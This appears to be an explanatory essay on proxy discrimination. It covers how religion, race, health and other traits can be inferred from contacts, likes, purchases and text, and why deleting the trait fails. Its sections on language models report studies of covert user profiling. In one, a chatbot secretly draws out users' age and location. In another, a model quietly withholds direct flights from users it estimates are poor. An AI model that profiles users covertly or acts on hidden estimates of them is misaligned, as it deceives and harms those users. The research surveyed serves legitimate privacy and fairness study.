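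The method relies on people using the same word differently under women's and men's pictures. In one example, a commenter writes "miss you baby" under a woman's picture, and another writes "cray cray baby" under a man's. The method learns a separate representation of "baby" for each gender, then checks which one better fits the comments under a new person's pictures.

The reported AUCs range from 0.94 to 0.98. For gender, the method reached 0.98, compared with 0.70 for a standard technique that uses only one representation per word.

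These numbers may be too high. The researchers divided each person's pictures by date and treated each period as a separate user, so "Alice from January to March" and "Alice from April to June" counted as two people. They don't say whether they kept all of a person's periods on the same side of the split between training and test data. If they didn't, the model could have scored well partly by recognizing Alice's friends and their favourite phrases. The playlist studies avoided this problem by keeping all of a user's playlists together.

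### Purchases

Purchases matter most for the lender, since payment data is common in credit scoring. *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories* (Berke, Pentland and colleagues, 2025) studied 4,248 US customers who had shared their Amazon histories, which contained about 1.8 million purchases. The study's model was deliberately simple and used only whether a customer had ever bought something in each of 1,619 product categories.

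It still inferred gender with an AUC of about 0.9 and whether a customer was Black with an AUC of 0.81. For smoking, the AUC was 0.73, the same as with Facebook likes. It was 0.63 for both marijuana and alcohol use, and only 0.61 for diabetes.

The abstract's much higher figure for diabetes, "over 0.8", covers only people who lived alone and didn't share their account. It makes sense to look at them separately because the survey asked whether *anyone* in the household had diabetes, and one person's shopping may reveal little about another's health. But only 61 of these people had diabetes, and the test set was a fifth of the data, so the test behind the 0.82 probably included only about a dozen of them.

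Individual purchases gave clearer clues about health and habits than about race. Buying a container for used needles multiplied the estimated odds of diabetes in the household by more than seven, and buying rolling paper multiplied the odds of marijuana use by more than thirty. Race was linked to many small differences in what people bought. Customers who bought pickles, for example, were more likely to be white and less likely to be Black.

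Berke and colleagues call their results lower bounds, since Amazon has far more customers and knows the exact products. Their data partly supports this, as predictions of race and diabetes were still improving when they added the last categories, although those for gender had almost levelled off. A lender may be able to infer less than Amazon, because a bank statement usually shows the shop and the amount but not the items bought.

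### Did Target know that a teenager was pregnant?

*How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (Duhigg, 2012), a *New York Times* article, tells the best-known story about what purchases reveal. A man went to a Target store near Minneapolis, furious that the company had sent his teenage daughter coupons for baby clothes. The manager apologized, then phoned a few days later to apologize again. By then the father had learned from his daughter that she was pregnant and due in August.

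There is good evidence that Target had a model to predict pregnancy. Andrew Pole, a statistician at the company, described the work to Duhigg and had presented it at a conference in 2010. He started with Target's baby-shower registry, where women had volunteered their due dates, and looked for changes in what they bought. He then used purchases of about 25 products, such as unscented lotion and mineral supplements, to calculate a score for every regular female shopper, including those who hadn't told Target they were pregnant.

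The evidence about the teenager is much weaker. It comes from one unnamed employee, and nothing in the article shows that the model had selected the teenager. Target told Duhigg that "almost all of your statements contain inaccurate information" but wouldn't say which ones.

In *Big Data*, Harford (2014) quotes Kaiser Fung, a data analyst who has built similar systems for retailers, on the "huge false positive issue". Nobody hears about the women who received the same coupons but weren't pregnant, and everyone on the mailing list may have received them.

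Machine Learning Times' *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?* adds that Target mixed its baby adverts with unrelated ones to disguise them, so the father shouldn't have noticed anything. This objection is weaker, because Duhigg doesn't say whether Target started doing this before or after the father's visit.

No accuracy figure for Target's model is public. The article's "87 percent" chance of pregnancy is for Jenny Ward, a fictional Atlanta shopper whom an employee used as an example. Details like this change as people retell the story. For example, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 170* places the teenager's family in Atlanta, the fictional shopper's city.

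### Would the results hold for other people?

Selective disclosure can skew these results, just as it can with contacts. Kosinski and colleagues took sexual orientation from the "Interested in" field on Facebook profiles, so they trained their model on the likes of openly gay men. Men who hide their orientation may like different things, perhaps on purpose. Unlike the two MIT students, Kosinski and colleagues didn't check their predictions on any such men.

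The samples are also unusual. Tricomi and colleagues recruited mostly through music groups on sites such as Reddit, and 68% of their volunteers were men. People who post a lot or make many playlists give a model more data than most people do. The extra data may matter less than it seems, since Kosinski and colleagues found that even a single random like improved predictions somewhat. *Predicting user demographics from music listening information* reports that one listening event per user was enough to beat always guessing the most common answer.

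Tastes change as well. Liking "Desperate Housewives", which ended in 2012, may suggest something different about a person now than it did then. Harford describes this kind of problem in Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of flu from what people searched for. It worked for several winters, then overstated the number of cases by almost a factor of two, possibly because alarming news stories had led healthy people to search for flu. Unlike an outsider with an old copy of the data, a platform can retrain its models as users disclose new information.

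A model trained in one country may also fail in another, where base rates differ and the same page may attract different people. The likes and purchase studies used only Americans. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) includes 212 people in India who shared their Google searches and YouTube histories, and it tests whether their religion and their voting preference in the 2024 election can be inferred. The researchers also recorded caste but left it out of their inference experiments because they feared that the results could legitimize algorithmic caste profiling. Their choice is understandable, but it leaves the people at risk without an estimate of their exposure.

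## What have large language models changed?

The model that predicted traits from Facebook likes had to be trained on data from thousands of people who had shared both their likes and their traits. Predicting another trait, or using data from another platform, required new examples and a new model. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, makes most of this work unnecessary. It has already learned a lot about the world from its training text, so a user can paste in a few paragraphs and ask what the writer is like.

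Suppose the lender's application form asks why applicants want the loan. Anna writes that she needs a car because there are no early buses on Sundays and her mother can't walk to the service any more. She doesn't mention her own religion, but a reader would guess that her mother goes to church and that Anna may well go too. A language model can make the same guess without any labelled examples. The clue is a relational proxy because it comes from Anna's tie to her mother. Earlier methods could use such a tie only if someone had recorded it as data, but a language model can find it in a sentence.

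### The first large test

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first comprehensive study of such guesses. In one example, a person complains about always getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, inferred that the person lived in Melbourne, where this unusual turn is common.

The main test used 5,814 comments from 520 profiles on the discussion site Reddit. The researchers read the comments and labelled each profile for as many of eight traits as they could: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. Nine language models then guessed the same traits. The most accurate, GPT-4, was right on its first guess 85.5% of the time and within its top three guesses 95.2% of the time. Its first-guess accuracy ranged from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex.

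The labels were themselves inferences, so the 85.5% measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers. The researchers counted only the labels they felt fairly sure of, about two per person, so the result doesn't mean that GPT-4 could infer 85% of anyone's traits. The traits tested didn't include religion, health or sexual orientation.

The savings in time and money matter more than the exact accuracy. The researchers took about 112 hours to label the profiles, or 13 minutes each. At that speed, checking a million loan applicants would take one person more than a century of full-time work. Staab and colleagues estimate that the models need about 1/240 of the time and 1/100 of the money.

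### Tracing a guess back to the posts

When someone has written thousands of posts, a guess about a sensitive trait is hard to check or prevent without knowing which posts gave the trait away. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) built a profiling system that keeps track of those posts. A language model reads each post separately and extracts the things it mentions, such as places, jobs, family roles and money worries, and the relationships between them. These become the points and links of a graph, each with a reference to its original post. The system also groups closely connected points and summarizes each group.

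To infer a trait, the system retrieves the parts of the graph that seem relevant. The model then guesses the trait and cites the entries it used, and the system looks up the posts behind them. For one fictional user, the system inferred a low income by combining remarks about budgeting, part-time work and student life, though no single post had stated it.

Khan and colleagues tested the system on two datasets. SynthPAI contains comments that language models wrote while playing invented people, and the test used 700 labels for 269 of these people. PANDORA contains real Reddit histories, and the test used 93,591 comments by 208 people who had shown their age or sex in a tag next to their username. The researchers removed comments they had flagged as stating either trait directly.

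They compared GraphProfiler with two other methods. Staab and colleagues' method gives the model all of a person's posts at once, while AutoProfiler, from *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025), uses language-model agents to build the profile in several steps. All three used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

| Method | SynthPAI (eight traits) | PANDORA (age and sex) |
|---|---|---|
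| All posts at once | 88.7% | 92.1% |
| AutoProfiler | 88.3% | 57.0% |
| GraphProfiler | 86.7% | 84.6% |

The simplest method was the most accurate on both datasets, although it failed for seven people whose histories were too long for the model. AutoProfiler did badly on PANDORA mainly because it finished only 144 of the 208 profiles. The scoring was fairly generous to all three methods, since an age range that contained the right age counted as correct, as did the right country when the label was a city.

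GraphProfiler adds a record of the evidence behind its predictions. When it correctly inferred age, education, occupation or sex, it mostly cited entries of the matching kind, such as stages of education when inferring education. For income, location, place of birth and relationship status, it relied more on indirect clues, including spending habits, cultural heritage and personal experiences. It usually needed few posts, and on PANDORA the median prediction cited about 3% of a person's history.

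One possible defence is to delete the few posts that gave the trait away. The researchers tested this on 30 people from each dataset whose traits the system had inferred correctly. They deleted every post the system had cited, rebuilt the graph and ran the inference again. The system still got the trait right in 73.3% of cases on PANDORA and 66.4% on SynthPAI, compared with 88.3% and 80.9% when they deleted the same number of random posts.

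The cited posts clearly mattered, but they account for only about 15 percentage points of the drop. Some of the rest may be chance, because the test used only cases where the first attempt had succeeded, and a second attempt would probably miss a few even with no posts deleted. In most cases the remaining posts were enough to infer the trait, because ordinary prose encodes it redundantly. Someone who wanted to hide a trait this way would have to keep deleting posts and testing whether it could still be inferred.

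### Conversations and memory

People tell chatbots things they would not post on Reddit. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 240 artificial conversations, since real ones would have been too sensitive to use. In each conversation, a language model played a user with a profile from a US health survey and was told to treat personal information as private by default. Another model tried to infer 21 traits from the conversation.

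It could recover between 33% and 41% of each profile, and its first guess was right for 76.5% of the traits it inferred. All but one of the conversations exposed at least one sensitive fact about mental health, such as the severity of a depression, and 45% exposed all six that the researchers had singled out. Some exposure is to be expected in conversations about mental health. A model working from a written profile may also include more hints than a real person would, although the overall amount of disclosure was similar to that in real counselling transcripts. More surprisingly, exposure wasn't concentrated in the longer conversations.

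A chatbot can also try to draw out personal information in conversation. In a simulation by Staab and colleagues, GPT-4 chatted with artificial users while secretly trying to find out their age, sex and location. It guessed correctly 59.2% of the time, even though the users had instructions not to reveal them.

Many assistants now keep notes about their users from one conversation to the next. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) analysed 2,050 such notes from 80 ChatGPT users. ChatGPT had created 96% of them without being asked, and 52% contained psychological insights about the user. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, found that users could see only a fraction of what the assistants had stored.

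The newest models may not need any clue to the trait itself if they can identify the writer. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, without web access or a list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, none of which had been public. It also found the username behind 69% of recent Reddit comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year. Once a model has a name, it can use any information it has about that person, possibly including their religion or politics.

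Most people have much less to fear from this method. Fable 5.2 was right only 2% of the time for Reddit users who hadn't posted in the forum during the previous year. Someone like Anna is more exposed to ordinary inference, which works on strangers.

### What a chatbot assumes about its user

Chatbots can make guesses about users without being asked. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Park and colleagues, 2026) points out that ChatGPT may be able to infer a user's income from a question about holiday plans.

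In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for guesses about users' traits inside a version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They used language models to write thousands of conversations with users of a given age, gender, education or social class. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the user's trait from the chatbot's internal representation of the conversation. The best probes were right 98% of the time for age, 97% for class, 96% for education and 94% for gender.

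Invented users may be caricatures, so real conversations are a harder test. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, trained probes on messages with explicit cues about the user, then tried to recover three models' estimates of users in natural conversations. The macro F1 score fell from about 0.98 to about 0.4. Probes trained on natural conversations reached about 0.7. The models had formed estimates of these users too, but represented them differently from traits a user had stated.

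A probe can show that information about a trait is present without showing that the chatbot uses it. To test for use, Chen and colleagues changed the internal estimate directly. When a user asked how to get to Hawaii, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's estimated class to low, it answered the same question by claiming that there were no direct flights. Across 30 questions for each trait, such changes altered the answers in the expected direction at least 93% of the time, as judged by GPT-4. A follow-up by the same group, *What Kind of User Are You?*, found estimates of the same four traits in several open chatbots.

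Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested whether ordinary cues have a similar effect. They wrote conversations that differed only in details such as a mention of Kwanzaa or playground games, then asked five small open models to recommend films. Cues associated with Black users and with children shifted the recommendations of all five models, while cues associated with white users shifted none. The more a cue changed a model's internal state, the more the model's recommendations tended to change.

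A different film list is fairly harmless, and some users will like it. But a chatbot can also act on a trait by hiding direct flights from people it assumes are poor, possibly without any mention of this in the conversation.

### Why a refusal proves little

Developers can train a model to refuse requests to infer personal traits. In Staab and colleagues' tests, Meta's models never refused, Anthropic's refused 2.8% of the time and Google's 10.7%. Many of Google's refusals involved comments about topics like domestic violence, which may have set off a different safety filter.

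In late 2026, models still rarely refused requests to identify a writer. The two Claude models that refused most often in Desai and colleagues' study did so for under 2% of texts. How often a model answered depended heavily on the setting. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but for only 14 when the researchers sent the same requests through the programming interface that developers use.

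A developer can also ban profiling in its usage policy, the terms that customers agree to. Such a ban gives the developer a reason to close an account, but the model can still infer traits. The ban is nearly impossible to enforce once people can download a model and run it on their own computers.

Even a perfect record of refusals would show only that the model doesn't *state* the trait. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the trait could still be guessed from an assistant's replies. It gave assistants a memory containing records that pointed to a sensitive trait, such as diabetes, a religion or money trouble. The assistants then handled routine messages that didn't require the trait, such as one about a hotel booking. A second model read only the incoming message and the reply, and made three guesses about the user's sensitive trait.

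When the assistants had instructions to protect the user's privacy, the results were:

| Assistant | Named the trait | Let the reader infer it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 37.4% |

To be helpful, an assistant might ask a hotel for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies without ever writing "diabetes". The hotel would learn almost as much as if the assistant had used the word. The second column subtracts guesses that were right even when the memory held no sensitive records. Each case counts as a leak if any of five replies revealed the trait, so the rate for a single reply would be lower.

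The privacy instruction helped. Without it, the rate for GPT-6.1 Sol was 40.8%, and the assistant completed its tasks about equally well with or without the instruction. But an auditor who searched the replies for the names of traits would have found almost no problems with three of the five assistants.

Asking the model directly is no more reliable. To find out what a model had inferred about a user, Holmov and colleagues gave it multiple-choice questions and measured the probability it assigned to each answer. They didn't rely on open questions, partly because the model might refuse or hedge. Their method can therefore recover an estimate even when the model would decline to state it.

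Information about a user can also affect a model's answer without appearing in its written reasoning. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues told Claude models that they were talking to various people, including well-known AI researchers. The models' behaviour shifted slightly for the famous researchers, but the models mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning in only 118 of 14,066 trials. The study was about recognizing individuals and didn't cover traits such as race or religion.

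A better check is to change the clue and compare the answers, as Yan and colleagues did with their matched conversations. Telling the model to ignore demographics is not a reliable remedy, since in their experiments it sometimes made the recommendations more stereotyped.

### Rewriting the text

If models can't be relied on to avoid these inferences, writers could try removing the clues first. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments in their dataset through a commercial tool that replaced names, places, dates, ages and similar details with asterisks. GPT-4's accuracy for location fell from about 86% to 55%, which is still high for text with every detected place name removed. The tool worked best on traits that people had more or less stated, where accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9%. For traits that took some reasoning to infer, accuracy fell only from 77.9% to 64.2%, since deleting a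 word like "Melbourne" leaves indirect clues such as a mention of the city's hook turns.

A language model can rewrite text more thoroughly because it can rephrase whole sentences. Desai and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 4 Argon to make writers' styles less recognizable without changing the meaning of their texts. They then measured how often models could still name the writer. For one set of private peer reviews, the success rate fell from about 41% to 15%. Claude Opus 5.5's rate fell from 16.8% to 10.4% for Reddit comments, but only from 34.7% to 31.4% for research papers.

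These figures are for identity. Traits may be harder to hide, because they are often revealed by what people write rather than by their style. Anna's sentence about her mother and the Sunday service would reveal just as much in somebody else's style. To hide the family's religion, she would have to leave out why she needs the car on Sundays, which is her reason for asking for the loan.

Tools that rewrite posts to hide the writer's traits can at least measure how well they work. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) has a language model infer the traits before and after the rewriting and compares the results. A good result applies only to the model used in the test, and the post may still be online when a better model comes out.

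## Why does deleting the trait from the data not work?

Even after the lender deletes religion from its files, its contact lists, group memberships, purchase records and loan applications can still reveal it.

In *Discrimination-Aware Data Mining*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) studied if-then rules that a program extracts from a database, such as "applicants from this district are bad risks". They showed that removing the protected columns isn't enough if someone also knows, for example, that most people in the district belong to one ethnic group. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) call ignoring the trait "fairness through blindness". They list redundant encoding, where other data carry much the same information as the trait, among the ways to defeat it. They cite the MIT students' study of Facebook friendships as a sign that deleting the "sex" and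 "interested in" fields would almost surely fail to hide that a man is gay. They add that a redundant encoding can have a discriminatory effect even when nobody knows it exists.

Barocas and Selbst presented the argument to lawyers in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016). They warned that a model with many variables will determine how relevant a protected trait is to the outcome "whether or not that information is an input" (quoted in Prince and Schwarcz, *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, 2020).

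### What a model can do without the trait

Write A for the deleted trait, X for everything left in the file and Y for the outcome, such as default. Suppose first that X determines A completely, so that there is a function g with g(X) = A. Now take any model f(X, A) that uses the trait. The model

h(X) = f(X, g(X))

gives every applicant the same result as f, but its only input is X. Any model flexible enough to represent h can behave exactly as though it had the trait.

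Usually X determines A only in part. The best prediction of Y is then a weighted average of the prediction for people with the trait and the prediction for people without it:

After a sensitive trait A is deleted from the data, a model's predictions can still depend on it through the remaining data X, such as social ties and likes. The expected outcome Y given X is an average of the expected outcomes for people with the trait (A = 1) and without it (A = 0), weighted by the probability of each given X: E[Y | X] = P(A = 1 | X) × E[Y | X, A = 1] + P(A = 0 | X) × E[Y | X, A = 0].

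Suppose that 12% of members default, compared with 4% of otherwise similar non-members. Ben's contacts gave him an 82% probability of being a member. If his contacts carry no other information about default, his predicted risk is 0.82 × 12% + 0.18 × 4%, or about 10.6%. The model only needs to learn that people with contacts like Ben's default about 10.6% of the time. It doesn't need to calculate the 82% as a separate step, and the lender doesn't need to have that figure on file.

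### Where the deleted weight goes

In linear regression, it's possible to calculate exactly what happens to the weight of a deleted trait. Let Y be a repayment score and S the share of an applicant's contacts who belong to the religion, from 0 to 1. Suppose the true relationship is

Y = 70 − 10A + 0 × S + e,

where e stands for everything else that affects repayment and is unrelated to A and S. Members score ten points lower on average, and having contacts who are members makes no difference in itself.

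Because of homophily, S helps to predict A. Suppose a regression of A on S has a slope of 0.8:

A = c + 0.8S + v.

Here c is a constant, and v is the part of A that S can't predict, which is uncorrelated with S. If the lender deletes A, substituting the second equation into the first gives

Y = 70 − 10(c + 0.8S + v) + e = (70 − 10c) − 8S + (e − 10v).

Since e and v are both uncorrelated with S, a regression of Y on S alone gives S a weight of −8, compared with zero when A was in the model. In general, deleting a variable changes the weight of a remaining one by the deleted variable's weight times its slope on the remaining variable, here −10 × 0.8.

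Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, because −8 is a wrong estimate of the effect of having such contacts. But for a lender who only wants to predict repayment from S, −8 is still the weight that gives the most accurate predictions.

Deleting the trait also turns part of the penalty for belonging to the religion into a penalty for knowing members. A non-member whose contacts are three-quarters members now scores six points lower than a non-member who knows no members, although neither lost points before. A member who knows no other members no longer loses any points.

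Deleting the trait does shrink the average gap between the groups. If 60% of a typical member's contacts are members, compared with 10% of a typical non-member's, the gap in predicted scores is 8 × 0.5, or four points instead of ten. In a linear model where the remaining variables have no effects of their own, the fraction of the gap that persists equals R², the share of the variation in A that those variables explain. Here R² is 0.4, but if the lender adds choir memberships and grocery purchases, R² can rise, and the gap moves back towards ten points.

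### Proxies that nobody chose

Prince and Schwarcz call a neutral practice "proxy discrimination" only when it disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful to the firm at least partly because it does so. That can happen when the firm intends to harm the group, or when the protected trait helps predict something the firm legitimately cares about.

In their main example, a life insurer's model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Membership is a relational proxy for both race and genetic risk. If the insurer added each person's genetic risk to the model, membership would probably stop predicting claims, but if it added race instead, membership would probably predict them as well as before. So the insurer is discriminating by genetic risk but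 probably not by race, even though its prices may hurt African Americans more. The insurer may not know that its model uses group membership.

In Prince's 2020 slide presentation, *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence*, Facebook likes stand in for race in predicting mortality, and shopping at a men's clothing store stands in for gender in predicting car-insurance claims.

Prince and Schwarcz consider proxy discrimination by models "virtually inevitable" when a trait contains predictive information that the permitted data can't supply more directly. The gene for Huntington's disease is the clearest case, because it determines whether a person will develop the disease. A model without genetic test results could instead use family history or visits to a support group's website, and more data would only help it find better proxies.

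More data can solve the problem when the trait is only correlated with the real cause. Suppose an employer needs tall workers but doesn't know applicants' heights. Sex is then a useful clue to height, and if the employer's model can't use sex, Netflix viewing is a useful clue to sex. Once the employer has the heights, neither clue improves the model's predictions.

Many traits fall somewhere in between. Sex helps to predict car-insurance claims partly because young women tend to drive more carefully than young men. Careful driving used to be hard to measure, but devices in cars can now record sudden stops. As insurers get this data, their models may rely less on proxies for sex.

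A real model will use proxies for the deleted trait only if the remaining data contains good enough ones and using them noticeably improves its predictions, so "inevitable" is still too strong. How often both conditions hold is an empirical question.

### How much do mortgage models reconstruct race?

In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) compared traditional statistical models with machine learning for predicting default on US mortgages. They distinguish two reasons a better model might affect racial groups differently. One is triangulation, in which the model reconstructs race from other variables. The other is flexibility, the ability to fit curves and combinations of variables that a simpler model misses.

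Flexibility can create a gap without reconstructing anything. Fuster and colleagues illustrate this in their slides with two groups of borrowers, one more varied than the other. Here is a version with numbers, in which default depends only on income:

| Income | Actual default rate | Prediction from a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 20% | 17.8% |
| $40,000 | 10% | 12.6% |
| $60,000 | 6% | 7.4% |
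| $80,000 | 4% | 2.2% |

Suppose half the borrowers in one group earn $20,000 and half earn $80,000, while in an equally large group half earn $40,000 and half earn $60,000. The average income is $50,000 in both groups, so a straight-line model predicts the same average default rate for both, 10%. A flexible model that fits the actual rates predicts an average of 12% for the first group, whose incomes vary more, and 8% for the second. Its predictions are more accurate but less equal, even though it hasn't learned anything about who belongs to which group.

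In the mortgage data, flexibility mattered far more than triangulation, to which Fuster and colleagues attribute at most about 8% of the gain in predictive accuracy. The split depends on whether race or the more flexible method is added first, but they report in a VoxEU column that the order doesn't change the qualitative result.

Fuster and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from new machine learning models. In their simulation of the credit market, machine learning increased the differences in interest rates but also helped disadvantaged groups get mortgages. So a ban on unequal results would have to specify whether it applies to approvals or interest rates.

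The 8% figure is evidence against the claim that machine learning's advantage comes mainly from inferring people's race. Inferring race added little to these predictions, but that doesn't show that race is hard to infer. The figure is also weak evidence about lenders with contact lists and shopping histories, which carry different information from mortgage records.

In *Big Data and Discrimination*, Gillis and Spiess (2019) found in a simulation that removing race from a lender's model left most of the difference in predicted default risk between white, Black and Hispanic applicants. They used real mortgage applications from the Boston area and simulated which borrowers would default, with race having no direct effect on default. They then trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on 2,000 applicants with about fifty variables each, and used it to predict risk for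 2,000 others.

In this simulation, race had no effect of its own on default, so the gap came from differences in other characteristics that do, not from the model reconstructing race. The experiment shows that banning race as an input can leave unequal results almost unchanged, but it can't show whether a model would reconstruct race if race did matter.

### Facebook's audiences without demographics

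Facebook tried deletion on a much larger scale. Its Lookalike Audiences tool takes a list of people from an advertiser and finds other users who resemble them. After civil-rights groups sued over housing discrimination, Facebook agreed in 2019 to offer a modified version, called Special Ad Audiences, for housing, credit and job adverts. This version ignored users' age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, postcode and "interested in" field.

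Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) compared the two tools in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*. They made lists of 10,000 people from public voter records, controlling the mix of men and women or of age groups. They gave each list to both tools, targeted the same advert at the resulting audiences and looked at who saw it. To test gender and age, they used a bland advert for Google's search engine so that the content wouldn't appeal much more to one group than another.

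When the list contained only women, women made up 96.1% of the people who saw the advert through the old tool and 91.2% of those who saw it through the new one. When the list contained only men, men made up over 99% and over 95%. Similarly, a list of people aged 18 to 24 produced audiences with an average age of about 22, whether or not the tool could use age.

Facebook doesn't report the race of the people who see an advert, so Sapiezynski and colleagues estimated it indirectly. Their results suggest that the new tool can reproduce racial skews too. They also found a weaker skew by political views.

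These figures measure who saw the adverts, which also depends on how Facebook delivers them within an audience. With the old tool, when the list was half men, about 70% of viewers were men. Delivery skews the results of both tools, though Meta later tried to reduce this with a separate system. It can't plausibly explain why viewers went from over 95% men to over 91% women when only the list changed.

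Sapiezynski and colleagues don't accuse Facebook of breaking the agreement. The tool was designed to find people similar to those on a list, so if everyone on the list is a woman, that means finding women. Facebook had removed gender from the inputs, but the advertiser's list reintroduced it as part of the target.

A real advertiser could do this without meaning to. When the researchers uploaded a list of Facebook's own employees, as an employer looking for similar workers might, the new tool's audience was heavily made up of men aged 25 to 34. A lender who asks for more people like its best existing customers could likewise reproduce their religious mix.

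### Traits the task didn't need

Prince and Schwarcz's argument applies to traits that help with a prediction. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) found that a model's internal representation can also reveal traits that have almost nothing to do with its task. They call this overlearning.

Researchers trained a neural network for one task, such as telling men's faces from women's. They then trained a second model to predict a different trait from the representations in the network's last internal layer.

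| Data | Original task | Trait recovered | Accuracy | Guessing the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face photos | Gender | Race | 62% | 43% |
| Face photos of 500 people | Gender | Identity | 34% | 1% |
| Medical records | Mortality risk | Age group | 33% | 16% |
| Tweets | Author's age | Author's identity | 38% | 7% |

The medical records case is closest to the lender's situation, because Song and Shmatikov removed age from the data before training. The second model still picked the correct age group out of nine about twice as often as guessing would.

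The result in the first row is more surprising because gender and race were almost uncorrelated in the photos, so knowing a person's race would hardly have helped to predict their gender. Even when the researchers trained the gender model on faces of only one race, they could still predict the race of new faces from its representations with 61% to 62% accuracy. Balancing the races in the training data wouldn't have prevented this.

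Still, 62% is a modest result against a baseline of 43%. A photo of a face already shows the person's race, so some of that information might remain in the representation only because the network doesn't discard it. The experiment also doesn't show that race affects the model's answers about gender.

Someone could also reuse a trained network's representation to predict a sensitive trait. Song and Shmatikov adapted each trained network to do this, using 2% to 10% as much data as in the original training set. On six of their seven datasets, the adapted networks beat ones trained from scratch on the same small sample. On the seventh, which contained medical records, they had no consistent advantage.

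A lender could train a model to predict default and later adapt it to predict religion, using a fairly small number of customers whose religion is labelled. Song and Shmatikov doubt that anyone can list everything a model has learned, and they recommend that regulators focus on how firms apply models. Concept erasure instead tries to remove the trait from the model's representation.

### Testing whether the trait is still there

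The lender can check for redundant encoding by trying to predict religion from everything else in its files. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) turns this idea into a formal test and links it to the "80% rule", a US guideline that flags possible disparate impact when one group's rate of favourable decisions is no more than 80% of another's.

The test uses the balanced error rate, the average of the error rate for people with the trait and the error rate for people without it. Random guessing gives 50%, even when the trait is rare.

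Suppose the lender approves 30% of members. It fails the 80% rule if it approves at least 37.5% of non-members. Anyone who knows its decisions could then guess religion by calling everyone it approves a non-member and everyone it refuses a member. At exactly 37.5%, this method is wrong about 30% of members and 62.5% of non-members, so its balanced error rate, the average of the two, is 46.25%. The error rate falls as the lender approves a larger share of non-members.

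The argument also works in reverse. If even the best possible predictor of religion has a balanced error rate above 46.25%, then no model that uses the same data and approves at least 30% of members can fail the rule. In general, the threshold is

1/2 − β/8,

where β is the share of members who get the favourable decision. Feldman and colleagues tested this on three datasets, and it wrongly declared the data safe only in a few cases very close to the threshold.

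The guarantee is of little use when approvals are rare. If the lender approves 1% of members, the threshold is 49.9%, which is almost impossible to distinguish from guessing. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) shows that a single model's decisions can also be very unequal even when they predict the trait poorly. For example, if a lender approves 1% of non-members and no members, predicting membership from its decisions has a balanced error rate of 49.5%.

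The result also depends on how strong the predictor is. If an auditor can't recover applicants' religion with a simple model, a better model might still do it, especially with added information about the applicants' contacts from outside the lender's files.

A bad result is even easier to misread, because it shows only that the files could support a proxy for religion, not that the lender's model uses one. If the files contain choir memberships, religion may be easy to predict, but a credit score based only on past repayments might have no relationship to religion. To find out whether the score uses a proxy, the auditor has to test the score itself, for example with the method that Tschantz discusses.

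### Deleting the proxies too

The lender could delete everything that reveals religion, as well as religion itself. The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act takes a similar approach. It stops health insurers and employers from using family medical history, participation in genetic research and visits to a genetic counsellor, as well as genetic test results. Prince and Schwarcz think such lists can work against people who deliberately pick a proxy. But a model can switch to something that isn't on the list, such as membership of a social-media group about genetics.

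In their mortgage simulation, Gillis and Spiess removed race and the ten variables most correlated with it. The gap in predicted risk shrank but didn't disappear.

Checking each column's correlation with the trait separately can also miss a perfect proxy. Suppose half of a religion's members shop on Fridays and half buy candles, and the same is true of non-members. Neither habit alone helps predict who is a member. But if the members who shop on Fridays are exactly the ones who buy candles, and the non-members who shop on Fridays are exactly the ones who don't, anyone who knows both habits can tell the two groups apart perfectly. A file with 100 columns has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three to check for such patterns.

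Gillis and Spiess show that a lender can't rely on checking which variables its model uses and deleting the suspicious ones. They drew ten samples from the same simulated population and fitted each with a lasso, a regression that drops most variables by setting their weights to zero. The ten models used noticeably different variables, but each racial group's predictions looked similar from one model to the next. If the lender deletes a variable, the next model may therefore just use a substitute.

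Deleting enough columns will eventually stop a model from inferring the trait, but the lender also loses information about who will repay. Ben's contact list might reveal both his religion and whether his business partners are going bankrupt, so deleting it to hide his religion also removes the information about his partners.

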